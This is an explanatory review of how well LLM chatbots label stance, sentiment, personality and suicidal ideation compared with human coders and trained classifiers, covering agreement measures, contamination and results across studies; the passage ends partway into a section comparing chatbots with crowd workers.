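# How well chatbots label stance, sentiment, personality and suicidal ideation, compared with human coders and trained classifiers

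## Text annotation, subjective labels and how agreement is scored

Text annotation, which social scientists also call coding, means giving each text a label from a fixed set. A political scientist might label tweets as favouring or opposing a policy, and a psychologist might label forum posts by whether the writer seems to be thinking about suicide. Researchers can then count the labels, compare them across groups or use them in a regression.

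For decades, people labelled texts by reading them or by training a statistical classifier on a sample that people had already labelled. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many researchers have instead used chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. A chatbot needs only written instructions and costs little per text. Researchers still disagree about how good its labels are. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, surveyed the published comparisons and found that chatbots did better than crowd workers and experts in some of them and worse in others.

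### From a concept to a dataset

Annotation begins with a construct, a concept that nobody can observe directly. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) works through an example from education research. The construct is how specific a student's study goals are, and the texts are students' written answers to a fixed list of questions.

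A codebook then gives annotators the definitions and rules for labeling the construct in text, ideally with examples. In the study-goals case, "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A student who names the day of the tutorial and promises to read the materials scores 1, and one who promises to read all five assigned articles scores 2.

Annotators apply the codebook. In careful work, at least two people label the same sample independently, compare results, and rewrite the rules where they disagreed. The reference labels, which the study treats as correct when it scores an annotator, come from this process or from another source. Many papers call them "gold" labels or "ground truth", though they also contain mistakes. If an annotator scores well enough on the sample, the researcher has that annotator label the remaining texts and then runs the planned analysis, such as testing whether students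 with more specific goals get better grades. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand how much agreement that analysis needs, and to keep the reference labels used for scoring out of the prompt.

### Four constructs and why readers disagree about them

Stance is a position for or against a target chosen by the researcher, such as a person, policy, movement or factual claim. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, defines stance as how someone would answer a proposition, and sentiment as positive or negative emotional valence. The two can easily differ. "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" is cheerful in tone but hostile to Trump. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" takes a clear position without emotional words, so the writer could be delighted or resigned. Even sentiment towards the target itself can differ from stance. One tweet in *Stance Detection on Social Media*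 (2020) clearly expresses negative sentiment towards Hillary Clinton and support for her.

Readers disagree about stance because they often have to infer it from information the text leaves out. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet calling Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field, where the target, the subject towards which stance is labelled, is Donald Trump. The tweet never mentions Trump, but someone who knows that the two men were rivals will mark it as against him. Burnham cites two tweets in a widely used 2016 dataset that both support the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision. The annotators labelled one as against Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because only some of them knew that Trump had quarrelled with the network. The phrasing of the target also matters, since a tweet in favour of "legalization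 of abortion" is against the "pro-life movement".

Sentiment is easy to label in a sentence like "I love this phone", but Mohammad (2016), in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, lists kinds of sentence that annotators label inconsistently. A report that France beat Germany is good or bad news depending on which team the reader supports. "The war has created millions of refugees" describes something terrible in neutral language, so one annotator labels the event and another labels the tone. Sarcasm can combine the speaker's enjoyment with contempt for the person being mocked, and a retweet doesn't always mean the retweeter agrees. Mohammad suggests asking annotators what kind of language the speaker uses, with a separate option for mockery. Under that rule, "Evolution makes no sense" is negative whatever the annotator thinks of evolution. Longer instructions could settle more cases,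 but Mohammad warns that annotators may not understand them or may not bother to.

Personality researchers mostly use the Big Five, five broad dimensions along which people's habits of thought, feeling and behaviour differ. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, divide each into three narrower facets. The table lists them with a sample item from a short version of their questionnaire, as it appears in *Big Five personality traits and coping strategies of Italian university students*. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them.

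| Trait | Facets | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | sociability, assertiveness, energy level | I am full of energy |
| Agreeableness | compassion, respectfulness, trust | I assume the best about people |
| Conscientiousness | organisation, productiveness, responsibility | I am reliable, others can always count on me |
| Negative Emotionality (Neuroticism) | anxiety, depression, emotional volatility | I worry a lot |
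| Open-Mindedness (Openness to Experience) | aesthetic sensitivity, intellectual curiosity, creative imagination | I am original, I come up with new ideas |

A personality trait is a tendency that holds over years and across many situations, but an annotator may see only a few hundred words written in one evening. Someone who is quiet online may also be talkative in person. Fang and colleagues use personality in social media posts as their example of a construct that the text may barely reveal. Researchers also have to choose whose view of the person to use. Psychologists usually ask people about themselves, but they also collect ratings from others. In *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, for example, the researchers averaged the reports of several observers for each participant. Self-reports have distortions of their own, since some people tend to agree with whatever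 a questionnaire states. Soto and John balanced their scales with reverse-worded items to cancel this out.

Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life or wishing to be dead. *Suicidality and Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* defines active ideation as thoughts of taking action together with a plan and an intent to act, and passive ideation as thoughts of death without a plan or intent. Other specialists draw the boundary differently, as the theories compared in the review *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* show. The interpersonal theory of suicide classes "I want to kill myself" as active ideation and treats plans as a further matter of intent, while the integrated motivational-volitional model does not separate passive from active ideation. Two competent readers can therefore give different labels to a post that states a wish to die by suicide but mentions no plan.

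Clinicians also differ in what they mean by "active" suicidal ideation. In interviews for *Beliefs about and approaches to youth suicide risk screening and triage*, some primary care staff took it to mean that the patient had a plan, while others took it to mean that the thoughts were recent or that they were about killing oneself rather than death in general. Most of the studies pooled in the meta-analysis *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* did not specify what kind of ideation they had recorded. Annotators labeling posts also have to work out whether the writer is joking about wanting to die, quoting a song or writing about a friend.

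### Crowd workers, experts, classifiers and chatbots

Crowd workers are people paid per item on an online platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), usually with little training. To guard against poor labels, researchers collect several answers per item and include hidden test items. Mohammad and colleagues collected at least eight answers per tweet on CrowdFlower. They labelled about 5% of the items themselves beforehand, mixed these in unannounced, and barred workers whose accuracy on them fell below 70% from continuing the task. Expert coders are researchers, clinicians or trained assistants who know the subject and have practised with the codebook. They cost more, so studies tend to use fewer of them and have them label fewer texts.

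A trained classifier is a statistical model fitted to human-labelled examples of one task. The oldest kind in common use is the bag of words, which ignores word order, counts how often each word occurs, and learns a weight for each count. Word embeddings replace each word with a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so a classifier trained on "furious" can apply some of what it learned to "livid". BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of it, are neural networks that process words in context. They learn general patterns of language from unlabelled text, and the researcher then fine-tunes them by adjusting their internal weights with labelled examples of the task. Burnham puts the minimum for measuring stance at 1,000 to 2,000 examples per topic, spread evenly across the labels.

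A prompted chatbot needs no such training set. The researcher describes the task in ordinary language, and the model produces the continuation it has calculated to be most probable, or one of the more probable ones, which the researcher reads as a label. When the prompt contains instructions alone, the method is called zero-shot. A prompt for a study of a city's congestion charge might read:

> Classify the stance of the tweet's author towards the congestion charge. Answer with one word: favour, against or neither.
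>
> Tweet: Two months in and I can finally hear birds on my street.
>
> Label:

The few-shot version puts some labelled examples before the text in question:

> Classify the stance of the tweet's author towards the congestion charge. Answer with one word: favour, against or neither.
>
> Tweet: One more tax on people who can't afford to live downtown.
>
> Label: against
>
> Tweet: Does anyone know if the charge applies on Sundays?
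>
> Label: neither
>
> Tweet: Two months in and I can finally hear birds on my street.
>
> Label:

The examples show the model how the researcher distinguishes between labels, here between asking about the charge and objecting to it, without changing the model itself. Researchers also vary the prompt by pasting in the whole codebook, assigning the model a role such as "expert in educational assessment", or asking it to reason before it answers. The model can return different labels for the same text on different runs. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and most annotation studies keep it at or near zero.

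### Measures of agreement

Accuracy is the share of texts on which an annotator's label matches the reference label. It misleads when one label is rare. If 10 posts in 100 show suicidal ideation, an annotator who never reports any is right 90% of the time and useless. Researchers therefore look at each label separately:

- precision = texts correctly given the label / all texts the annotator gave it
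- recall = texts correctly given the label / all texts that should have it
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. An annotator with perfect precision who finds only a tenth of the relevant posts gets an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55. With more than two labels, researchers have to decide how to combine the F1 scores for each label. Mohammad and colleagues average the scores for "favour" and "against" and leave out "neither", which then affects the result only when an annotator confuses it with one of the other labels.

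Unweighted average recall is the average of the recall for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. An annotator who never reports suicidal ideation has a recall of 0% on the posts that show it and 100% on the rest. The average is 50%, the same as the expected score from tossing a coin.

These measures need one set of labels to serve as correct. When two coders have equal standing, the usual question is how much more often they agree than they would by luck. Cohen's kappa answers it with the formula

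κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed share of agreement and Pe is the share to expect from chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 texts as positive, and 4 of those texts are the same:

| | B: positive | B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: positive | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A: negative | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

If two coders each mark 10 of 100 texts positive and 4 of those texts are the same, they agree on 4 + 84 = 88 texts, or 88%. If each had chosen ten texts at random, both would be expected to mark the same text positive 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and negative 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.33. If both coders had marked half the texts positive and still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.76. With coder A as the reference,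 coder B has an accuracy of 88%, an F1 of 0.40 and an unweighted average recall of 67%, and a paper could accurately report any of these scores, or the kappa of 0.33, for the same labels.

The guide *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) lists low kappa despite nearly complete agreement as one of the

 statistic's paradoxes. In this example the low value seems fair, because the coders agreed on only 4 of the 16 texts that at least one of them marked as positive.

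Cohen's kappa handles two coders and unordered labels. Krippendorff's alpha is more general. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Do / De

where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement to expect by chance, using the labels of all coders pooled together. For two coders and a yes-or-no label this becomes 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁), where n is the total number of labels, d the number of texts on which the coders differ, and n₀ and n₁ the numbers of negative and positive labels. The table above has 200 labels, 12 disagreements, 180 negatives and 20 positives, which gives 0.34, almost the same as kappa. The advantage of alpha appears in messier data. It accepts any number of coders and copes with gaps where someone skipped a text. It can also weight disagreements by size: on a 0-to-2 score treated as evenly spaced, a 0 against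 a 2 counts four times as heavily as a 0 against a 1.

Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but there is no fixed threshold for good enough agreement in between. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use* reports that content analysts generally treat values above 0.8 as good and values from 0.68 to 0.8 as allowing tentative conclusions. The statisticians Landis and Koch use a different scale, on which anything from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* repeats Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the labels will be used.

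### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent the labels would be if another coder, or the same coder on another day, repeated the work. Validity is how well the labels measure the intended construct. Labels need some reliability to be valid, but highly reliable labels can still be invalid. For example, if two coders rating study goals both give extra credit to goals that are easy to measure, they will agree closely, but their scores will mix measurability with the construct they were meant to rate.

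The difference between consistent and correct labels matters more with chatbots. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly identical labels each time it gets the same text and prompt, so its near-perfect agreement with itself is almost no evidence that the labels are right. Fang and colleagues trace how random and systematic errors affect an analysis. Random error usually weakens the relationships being studied, and more data can partly make up for that. Systematic error, such as mislabeling one group's slang as hostile, biases the conclusion, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

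### Where reference labels come from

An accuracy of 85% is 85% agreement with something, and studies of chatbots have used very different things.

| Source of reference labels | What a high score shows | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of crowd workers | The annotator labels as a typical worker would | A better reader than the crowd loses points for it |
| Expert coders | The annotator applies the codebook as specialists do | Experts disagree, and they label few texts |
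| A known fact, such as a politician's party | The annotator can recover the fact from the text | The text may contain no sign of it |
| A questionnaire the writer filled in | The labels match the writer's self-description | Self-descriptions carry response habits |
| A proxy, such as the forum a post came from | The annotator can tell the forums apart | People post in a forum for many reasons |

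Scoring labels against a known fact about the writer, or against a proxy, can test something other than what the task is meant to measure. Burnham's definition of stance detection covers only what a text expresses, which rules out guessing someone's party from a message about something else. An annotator who answers "no stance" to such a message follows that definition but is marked wrong if the answer key is party membership. Similarly, a post in a suicide support forum may come from a worried sister. If the forum is used as the reference, a careful reader who notices this and labels the post as not suicidal is marked wrong.

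Researchers also choose which texts get a reference label. Mohammad and colleagues kept a stance label only when at least 60% of the workers agreed on it, which excluded 28% of the tweets. Haman built a test set by having three language models label the texts, keeping a label only when all three agreed, and then checking the results by hand. Both procedures produce cleaner reference labels by dropping texts without enough agreement, so scores against those labels measure performance on the clearer cases. An annotator that does well on them may do worse on a researcher's full collection, which still includes the ambiguous texts.

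## Chatbots relabelling existing stance and sentiment datasets

The quickest way to test a chatbot as an annotator is to have it relabel a dataset that people have already labelled. The researcher hides the existing labels, sends each text to the chatbot with a short instruction, and counts how often its labels match the human ones. This doesn't require recruiting coders or writing a codebook, and the first papers of this kind appeared within about a month of ChatGPT's release. Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, tested the chatbot on 25 public datasets, including sentiment and stance datasets, and found that it scored on average about 25% below the best existing systems.

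The design takes the old human labels as correct, so the original annotators' mistakes count against the chatbot.

### One prompt and five Twitter datasets

In *Can ChatGPT Reproduce Human-Generated Labels?*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, label tweets from five datasets. The first had 3,658 tweets that crowd workers had labelled for stance on four COVID-19 topics. The second had 9,895 tweets labelled for sentiment, from the text-analysis competition SemEval-2017. The third had 2,289 tweets containing anti-Asian hate speech, replies opposing it, or neutral remarks. The fourth had 17,571 tweets by bots and by people. For the fifth, the researchers themselves labelled 2,205 tweets from the first eleven days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as pro-Ukraine, pro-Russia or not sure.

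All five tasks used the same prompt template. It contained the topic, if there was one, the possible labels, and an instruction to give a label and an explanation. It didn't define the labels, so it didn't show how the original annotators had distinguished, for example, hateful tweets from rude ones.

GPT-3.5's accuracy averaged 0.609, well above the one-third expected from random guessing among three labels. It was highest for sentiment (0.649), followed by bots (0.639), COVID stance (0.612), the Ukraine war (0.573) and hate speech (0.571). On hate speech, however, labelling every tweet "neutral" would have been more accurate, because the human annotators had given 58.7% of those tweets that label.

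The results for each label vary far more than the averages do. The last two columns compare how often the humans and GPT-3.5 used each label.

| Dataset | Label | Precision | Recall | Share, humans | Share, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID stance | In favour | 0.591 | 0.719 | 37.3% | 45.3% |
| | Against | 0.540 | 0.747 | 23.9% | 33.2% |
| | Neither | 0.767 | 0.426 | 38.8% | 21.5% |
| Sentiment | Positive | 0.813 | 0.514 | 42.7% | 27.1% |
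| | Negative | 0.575 | 0.623 | 13.5% | 14.6% |
| | Neutral | 0.593 | 0.790 | 43.8% | 58.4% |
| Hate speech | Hate | 0.353 | 0.969 | 18.7% | 51.7% |
| | Counterspeech | 0.791 | 0.610 | 22.6% | 17.6% |
| | Neutral | 0.812 | 0.427 | 58.7% | 30.7% |
| Ukraine war | Pro-Ukraine | 0.769 | 0.297 | 42.5% | 16.3% |
| | Pro-Russia | 0.671 | 0.827 | 24.5% | 31.0% |
| | Not sure | 0.455 | 0.741 | 33.0% | 52.7% |
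| Bots | Bot | 0.951 | 0.226 | 46.1% | 10.9% |
| | Human | 0.601 | 0.990 | 53.9% | 89.1% |

Accuracy in the COVID data varied as much by topic as by label. It was 0.743 for wearing masks, 0.657 for stay-at-home orders, 0.565 for the US health official Anthony Fauci and 0.451 for keeping schools closed, probably in part because some topics leave more for the reader to infer. A researcher who had checked this prompt on mask tweets and then used it on tweets about schools would have mislabelled more than half of them.

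Zhu and colleagues seem to have swapped two columns when describing their Ukraine results. The researchers considered 938 tweets pro-Ukraine, and their text says GPT-3.5 labelled 59% of these, or about 550, as pro-Russia. But their table shows that GPT-3.5 used the pro-Russia label only about 650 times in total and that two-thirds of those uses were correct, so it can have mislabelled at most about 220 pro-Ukraine tweets this way. The figures fit if GPT-3.5 labelled 59% of the pro-Ukraine tweets "not sure" and 11% pro-Russia, which would mean it rarely mistook one side for the other.

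### How errors distort a count

Social scientists often want a total rather than individual labels: what share of tweets is hateful, and whether that share is rising. Precision and recall together determine how far off the total will be:

share the chatbot labels = true share × recall / precision

For hate speech this gives 18.7% × 0.969 / 0.353, or 51.3%. GPT-3.5 actually labelled 51.7% of the tweets as hateful, and the small gap comes from rounding and from 22 tweets for which it gave no usable label. In a batch of 1,000 tweets, the humans would mark 187 as hateful. GPT-3.5 would label 181 of those as hateful, along with 332 that the humans had not, so a paper based on its labels would report that half the tweets were hateful when the human count was under a fifth.

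These errors would also distort measured trends. Those 332 wrongly flagged tweets are 41% of the tweets that weren't hateful. Suppose the chatbot had the same error rates a year later, when only 2% of tweets were hateful. In every 1,000 tweets, it would find 19 of the 20 hateful ones and wrongly flag about 400 others, so it would label 42% of tweets hateful. The true share of hateful tweets would have fallen by almost nine-tenths, but the measured share would have fallen only from 51% to 42%.

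In the Ukraine data, GPT-3.5's errors reversed which side appeared to have more support. The researchers labelled 938 tweets pro-Ukraine and 539 pro-Russia, but GPT-3.5 labelled nearly twice as many tweets pro-Russia as pro-Ukraine. This was because it labelled so many pro-Ukraine tweets "not sure", although it seldom confused the two stances.

A total can also be roughly right by luck, because errors cancel out. GPT-3.5 labelled 14.6% of the sentiment tweets negative, close to the humans' 13.5%, but it missed more than a third of the tweets the humans had labelled negative and labelled others negative that they had not. Anyone who used its labels to check, for instance, whether negative tweets got more replies than the rest would be comparing badly sorted groups.

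### The claim of state-of-the-art stance detection

A few months before Zhu's paper, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2022) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *How would Stance Detection Techniques Evolve after the Launch of ChatGPT?* They asked ChatGPT for each tweet's attitude towards a named target and reported results that matched or beat the state of the art. Their first dataset was SemEval-2016, the stance tweets that Mohammad and colleagues had labelled with crowd workers. ChatGPT's F1 was 78.0 for Hillary Clinton, 69.0 for the feminist movement and 59.3 for the legalisation of abortion, compared with 54.5, 54.6 and 50.9 for the best earlier model that had not been trained on those targets.

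On P-Stance, a set of tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, ChatGPT scored between 79.4 and 83.2, a point or two higher than a BERT model fine-tuned on most of the dataset. On abortion, however, fine-tuned BERT scored higher than ChatGPT, with 66.3.

The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues got scores from 59 to 78 on SemEval-2016, and Zhu and colleagues got accuracies from 45% to 74% across the COVID topics. "State of the art" meant that ChatGPT beat models that scored in the low fifties, which a chatbot can do while still mislabelling a large share of tweets.

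The scoring rules also favoured the earlier paper, though only slightly on SemEval-2016. Zhang's team, like Mohammad and colleagues, left "neither" out of the average F1. Applying the same rule to Zhu's COVID labels raises the average from 0.61 to 0.64. The advantage is larger on P-Stance, because Zhang's team used only its favour and against labels. Random guessing between two labels is right half the time, and the annotator never has to decide whether a tweet takes a position.

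ChatGPT did much worse on VAST, a collection of English texts on thousands of topics, most of which appear only a few times. Yan, Zhou and Tsang (2024), in *Collaborative Knowledge Infusion for Low-resource Stance Detection*, gave ChatGPT 100 of the texts in June 2023, and it labelled 47 correctly. With so few texts, the true rate could plausibly be between 37% and 57%. They also cite an earlier test in which ChatGPT reasoned before answering and reached an F1 of 62.3. Their own trained classifier scored 80.7 on the full test set.

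### Opposite errors on neutral texts

GPT-3.5 had a lot of trouble with "neutral" and similar labels in Zhu and colleagues' data, using them too often in some cases and too rarely in others. On COVID stance it used "neither" too rarely, marking 35% of the tweets that crowd workers had called "neither" as in favour and another 22% as against.

One tweet in the paper suggests how a model might assign too many stances. The tweet insults people who refuse to wear masks and includes a string of hashtags, one of which is about staying at home. GPT-3.5 labelled it as strongly in favour of stay-at-home orders and cited that hashtag as a reason. The label is defensible, but a stricter coder might say the tweet is only about masks.

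With the same template, GPT-3.5 overused "neutral" when labelling sentiment, giving that label to 44% of the positive tweets and 36% of the negative ones. In the paper's example, a football supporter doubts that Middlesbrough will win because midwinter is "when we implode". GPT-3.5 labelled the tweet neutral on the grounds that it asks a question and expresses some uncertainty, though many readers would find it gloomy.

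Yan and colleagues also describe a bias towards neutral on VAST, which they suggest may come from ChatGPT's training to give mild, friendly answers, but their table shows no such bias. ChatGPT labelled 34 texts neutral, the same as the number of neutral texts in the sample. However, only 11 of those labels were correct. It assigned a stance to most of the neutral texts and labelled 23 texts neutral that took a side.

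Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, partly explain why a model leans one way on some texts and the other way on others. They scored pairs of texts and targets from 0 to 1 for how much the reader has to infer, using questions such as whether the text names the target, is sarcastic or requires background knowledge. Then they looked at how the errors of four models changed along the scale. On SemEval-2016 texts scoring between 0.1 and 0.2, GPT-4o-mini was right 86% of the time and almost never used the label "none". Its mistakes on texts that required little inference tended to be false "against" labels. On texts scoring above 0.8, it used "none" three times out of four, and its accuracy was below 40%.

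Whether defaulting to "none" counts as an error depends on the dataset. In SemEval-2016, the indirect tweets often imply a stance, and the annotators labelled it. In VAST, many of the indirect texts are neutral according to the reference labels, so a model that defaults to "none" on them is often marked correct. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4o-mini also produced the inference scores. Two other language models scored a sample of 200 similarly (alpha 0.77), but no human coders checked the scores.

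The definition of "neutral" also varies between datasets. The label can cover a writer who weighs both sides, a writer who never mentions the target, and a text that the coder couldn't understand. VAST's neutral texts include some unrelated to the target. A classifier trained on VAST learns that convention from the examples. In Yan and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model had an F1 of 95.0 on neutral texts for topics absent from its training data, against 59.0 on favourable texts and 65.7 on opposed ones. A chatbot with a one-line prompt gets no such examples, so a low score on "neutral" may reflect a different definition as much as poor comprehension.

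### Contamination

Chatbots learn largely from web text, which can include the public datasets used to test them. A chatbot may then do well on a dataset partly because it has trained on it, a problem researchers call contamination. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (Aiyappa, An and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds. In the worse kind, the model has trained on the texts together with their labels. In the milder kind, it has trained only on the texts, which can still raise its score because familiarity with the kind of text helps.

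They also describe a way for test data to leak into training that didn't exist with older models. OpenAI was updating ChatGPT partly with material users typed into it. Researchers who pasted in test tweets to evaluate the chatbot may therefore have added those tweets to its training data, and those who included labelled examples in the prompt may have added some of the correct labels too.

Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to label stance in SemEval-2016 and P-Stance tweets in December 2022. Aiyappa and colleagues repeated the test with later versions. On the three SemEval-2016 targets, average F1 was 8.6 points higher than in Zhang's test with the version of 30 January 2023, but only 1.9 points higher with the version of 13 February. On P-Stance, the gain was only 0.3 points with the February version, the only one they could test on that dataset.

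Either leaked tweets or an ordinary improvement in the model could explain the rise in January, but a leak doesn't easily explain the fall two weeks later. The researchers also changed their procedure between January, when they typed many tweets into the same chat and earlier tweets might have influenced later answers, and February, when they started a new chat for each tweet. They were also unsure which of two columns in Zhang's tables matched their measure. They conclude that the results can neither prove nor disprove a leak, and that nobody outside OpenAI can rule one out.

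A high score on a public test set shows that a chatbot can reproduce those labels, but it may have memorised them rather than worked them out from the texts. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the chatbot would label a researcher's own collection, which it can't have memorised. Low scores are easier to interpret, because leaked test data raises scores. GPT-3.5 mislabelled nearly four in ten of the COVID tweets, even if it had seen some of them in training.

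Kocoń and colleagues extend this reasoning to argue that ChatGPT probably hadn't trained on most of their 25 datasets, given how far it fell behind the best systems. This inference is less secure, because partial exposure to the datasets could have raised a terrible score to a mediocre one.

Dataset makers can plant a unique string of characters in their files, so that developers can filter the files out and others can test whether a model recognises the string. For existing datasets, a better remedy is to test on labels that the model can't have seen, such as the Ukraine labels that Zhu's team made for their study. Accuracy was 0.573 on those labels and 0.612 on the public COVID labels. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, because the datasets also differ in topic, annotators and label set.

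### Sentiment and emotion in twelve languages

Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, used GPT models to relabel nearly 48,000 tweets, headlines and Reddit comments in 12 languages. They compared GPT-3.5 with two versions of GPT-4, mostly using prompts close to the original annotators' instructions.

Their English sentiment tweets came from the same 2017 competition as Zhu's. GPT-3.5 had an accuracy of 0.673, close to the 0.649 that Zhu's team had found. The two groups worked separately and used different prompts, so the similar results make both figures more believable. GPT-3.5's F1 of 0.685 was also slightly higher than the 0.677 of the competition's best system.

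The newer models did worse, with F1 falling to 0.633 for GPT-4 and 0.615 for GPT-4 Turbo, and the models ranked in the same order in Arabic. Rathje and colleagues traced the drop to neutral tweets, which GPT-4 was more likely to label positive or negative. Zhu's team had found that GPT-3.5 labelled too many tweets neutral, so moving to a newer model may replace one bias with its opposite. Researchers who changed models partway through a project could mistake the resulting shift in labels for a change in public mood.

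Each new version of GPT, however, was better at labelling emotions such as anger and joy. F1 rose from 0.720 to 0.782 in English and from 0.678 to 0.785 in Indonesian, which brought GPT about level with fine-tuned classifiers in both languages. GPT remained behind the classifiers on offensive language, scoring 0.746 against their 0.829 in English.

Results were weaker and less even for sentiment in eight African languages. The best GPT version scored 0.682 in Hausa but 0.448 in Tsonga. Trained classifiers scored higher than GPT in seven of the eight languages, including Igbo, where they led by 0.830 to 0.622. GPT was very slightly ahead in Amharic. The comparisons favour GPT a little, because for each language the researchers picked the version that had scored best on the test.

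They also checked for contamination, using 213 news headlines from a dataset available only on request. People had rated the headlines from 1 to 7 for sentiment and four emotions. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the human ratings at between 0.56 and 0.74, and GPT-4's at between 0.66 and 0.75, so the models could rate headlines whose labels they had almost certainly never seen. But these correlations can't be compared with the accuracy scores on the public tweets, so the check doesn't show how much any exposure to the tweets' labels had raised those scores.

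### Scores with newer models

On stance, models from 2026 score much higher than the early ones. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested several on all 3,006 VAST test texts. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection* (Sabbaghan, Zareian Jahromi and Caragea, 2026) covered the other three datasets. The table compares their results for a single zero-shot prompt with the early results.

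| Dataset | Early result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| VAST, accuracy | 47% (ChatGPT, 100 texts) | 78.5% (GPT-5.6) |
| COVID-19 stance, mean F1 | 61 (GPT-3.5) | 82.1 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| SemEval-2016, F1 for Clinton, feminism, abortion | 78.0, 69.0, 59.3 (ChatGPT) | 89.2, 79.6, 69.5 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| P-Stance, F1 for Trump, Biden, Sanders | 83.2, 82.0, 79.4 (ChatGPT) | 92.6, 86.3, 84.1 (Gemini 3 Flash) |

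The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because Zhu's team used the training portion of the COVID data, for example, and the prompts differ throughout. But a 20-point improvement on COVID stance is too big for such differences to explain. The score on school closures, Zhu's worst topic, is now 76.0. Gemini's average also beats the best classifier that the dataset's creators trained in 2021, which scored 79.8, though Yan and colleagues later trained one that scored 85.8. On VAST, a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, still scores slightly higher than GPT-5.6, at 79.3% against 78.5%. GPT-5.6 labelled the whole test set for $3.90 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and might score higher with it on.

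With the same kind of prompt, Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, lagged behind other models, averaging 69.8 on the COVID data and only 38.2 on school closures. Part of the progress since 2022 has also come from better procedures. Sabbaghan and colleagues reproduce earlier results in which GPT-3.5 scored 59.5 on SemEval-2016 with a plain prompt. *MSME* (2025) reached 74.7 with the same model by splitting the task into stages with several "expert" roles.

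A model's score can depend heavily on the prompt. In *MoPrO-SD* (Sabbaghan, Gyawali and colleagues, 2026), Mistral Small 3.2 scored 53.9 on SemEval-2016 with a basic prompt and 67.1 when asked to reason first. Four months earlier, a team that included some of the same researchers had reported 77.2 for the same model and dataset, though differences in scoring may explain some of the gap between 53.9 and 77.2.

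Chatbots' performance on neutral texts is still hard to predict. Neutral is now GPT-5.6's best category on VAST, with an F1 of 82.1. In a set of Chinese conversations that Li and colleagues also tested, it is the model's worst, with an F1 of 58.7, compared with 79.5 for "against" and 82.7 for "favour".

SemEval-2016 has been public for a decade, so contamination is a bigger worry for these models than it was for ChatGPT. *MoPrO-SD* introduced 2,000 newly labelled vaccine tweets, on which the human annotators agreed well (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78). Five open-weight models scored between 38 and 60 on these tweets with the basic prompt, compared with 54 to 74 on SemEval-2016. With better prompts, the best model reached 69 on the new tweets. The models may have scored higher on SemEval-2016 because they had memorised its test tweets, or because the vaccine tweets are harder.

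*Op-Fed* (2025) tested leading commercial models on newly annotated transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's policy meetings. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the stance task, with an accuracy of 0.61. That is barely better than always guessing the most common label, even though the researchers had left out passages with ambiguous labels. Central bankers' discussions are very different from tweets about face masks, and a good score on one is a poor guide to performance on the other.

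Progress on sentiment is harder to measure because the recent studies used different datasets. GPT-4o labelled 80.7% of 900 Persian social media texts correctly in *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025). In *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), GPT-4.1 reached 83% on posts from online health communities, and 86% when the prompt included examples drawn from experts. These figures are well above the 65% to 67% that GPT-3.5 scored on the 2017 tweets, but the texts in the recent studies may be easier to label.

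Chatbots also still have difficulty with neutral texts. GPT-4o's most common mistake in Persian was to label negative texts as neutral. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measured sentiment towards particular aspects of a product or service. A GPT model with a basic prompt found more than 90% of the positive and negative cases but only 46% of the neutral ones, and its overall accuracy was 84%.

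## Comparisons with crowd workers and experts against a separate answer key

A relabelling study can't show that a chatbot is more accurate than the people who labelled the dataset, because every disagreement counts as the chatbot's error. Suppose crowd workers label 80% of a set of yes-or-no texts correctly, a chatbot labels 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 72% of the texts and both wrong on 2%, so they will agree on 74%. If the researcher treats the workers' labels as correct, the chatbot's measured accuracy will be 74% and the workers' will be 100%.

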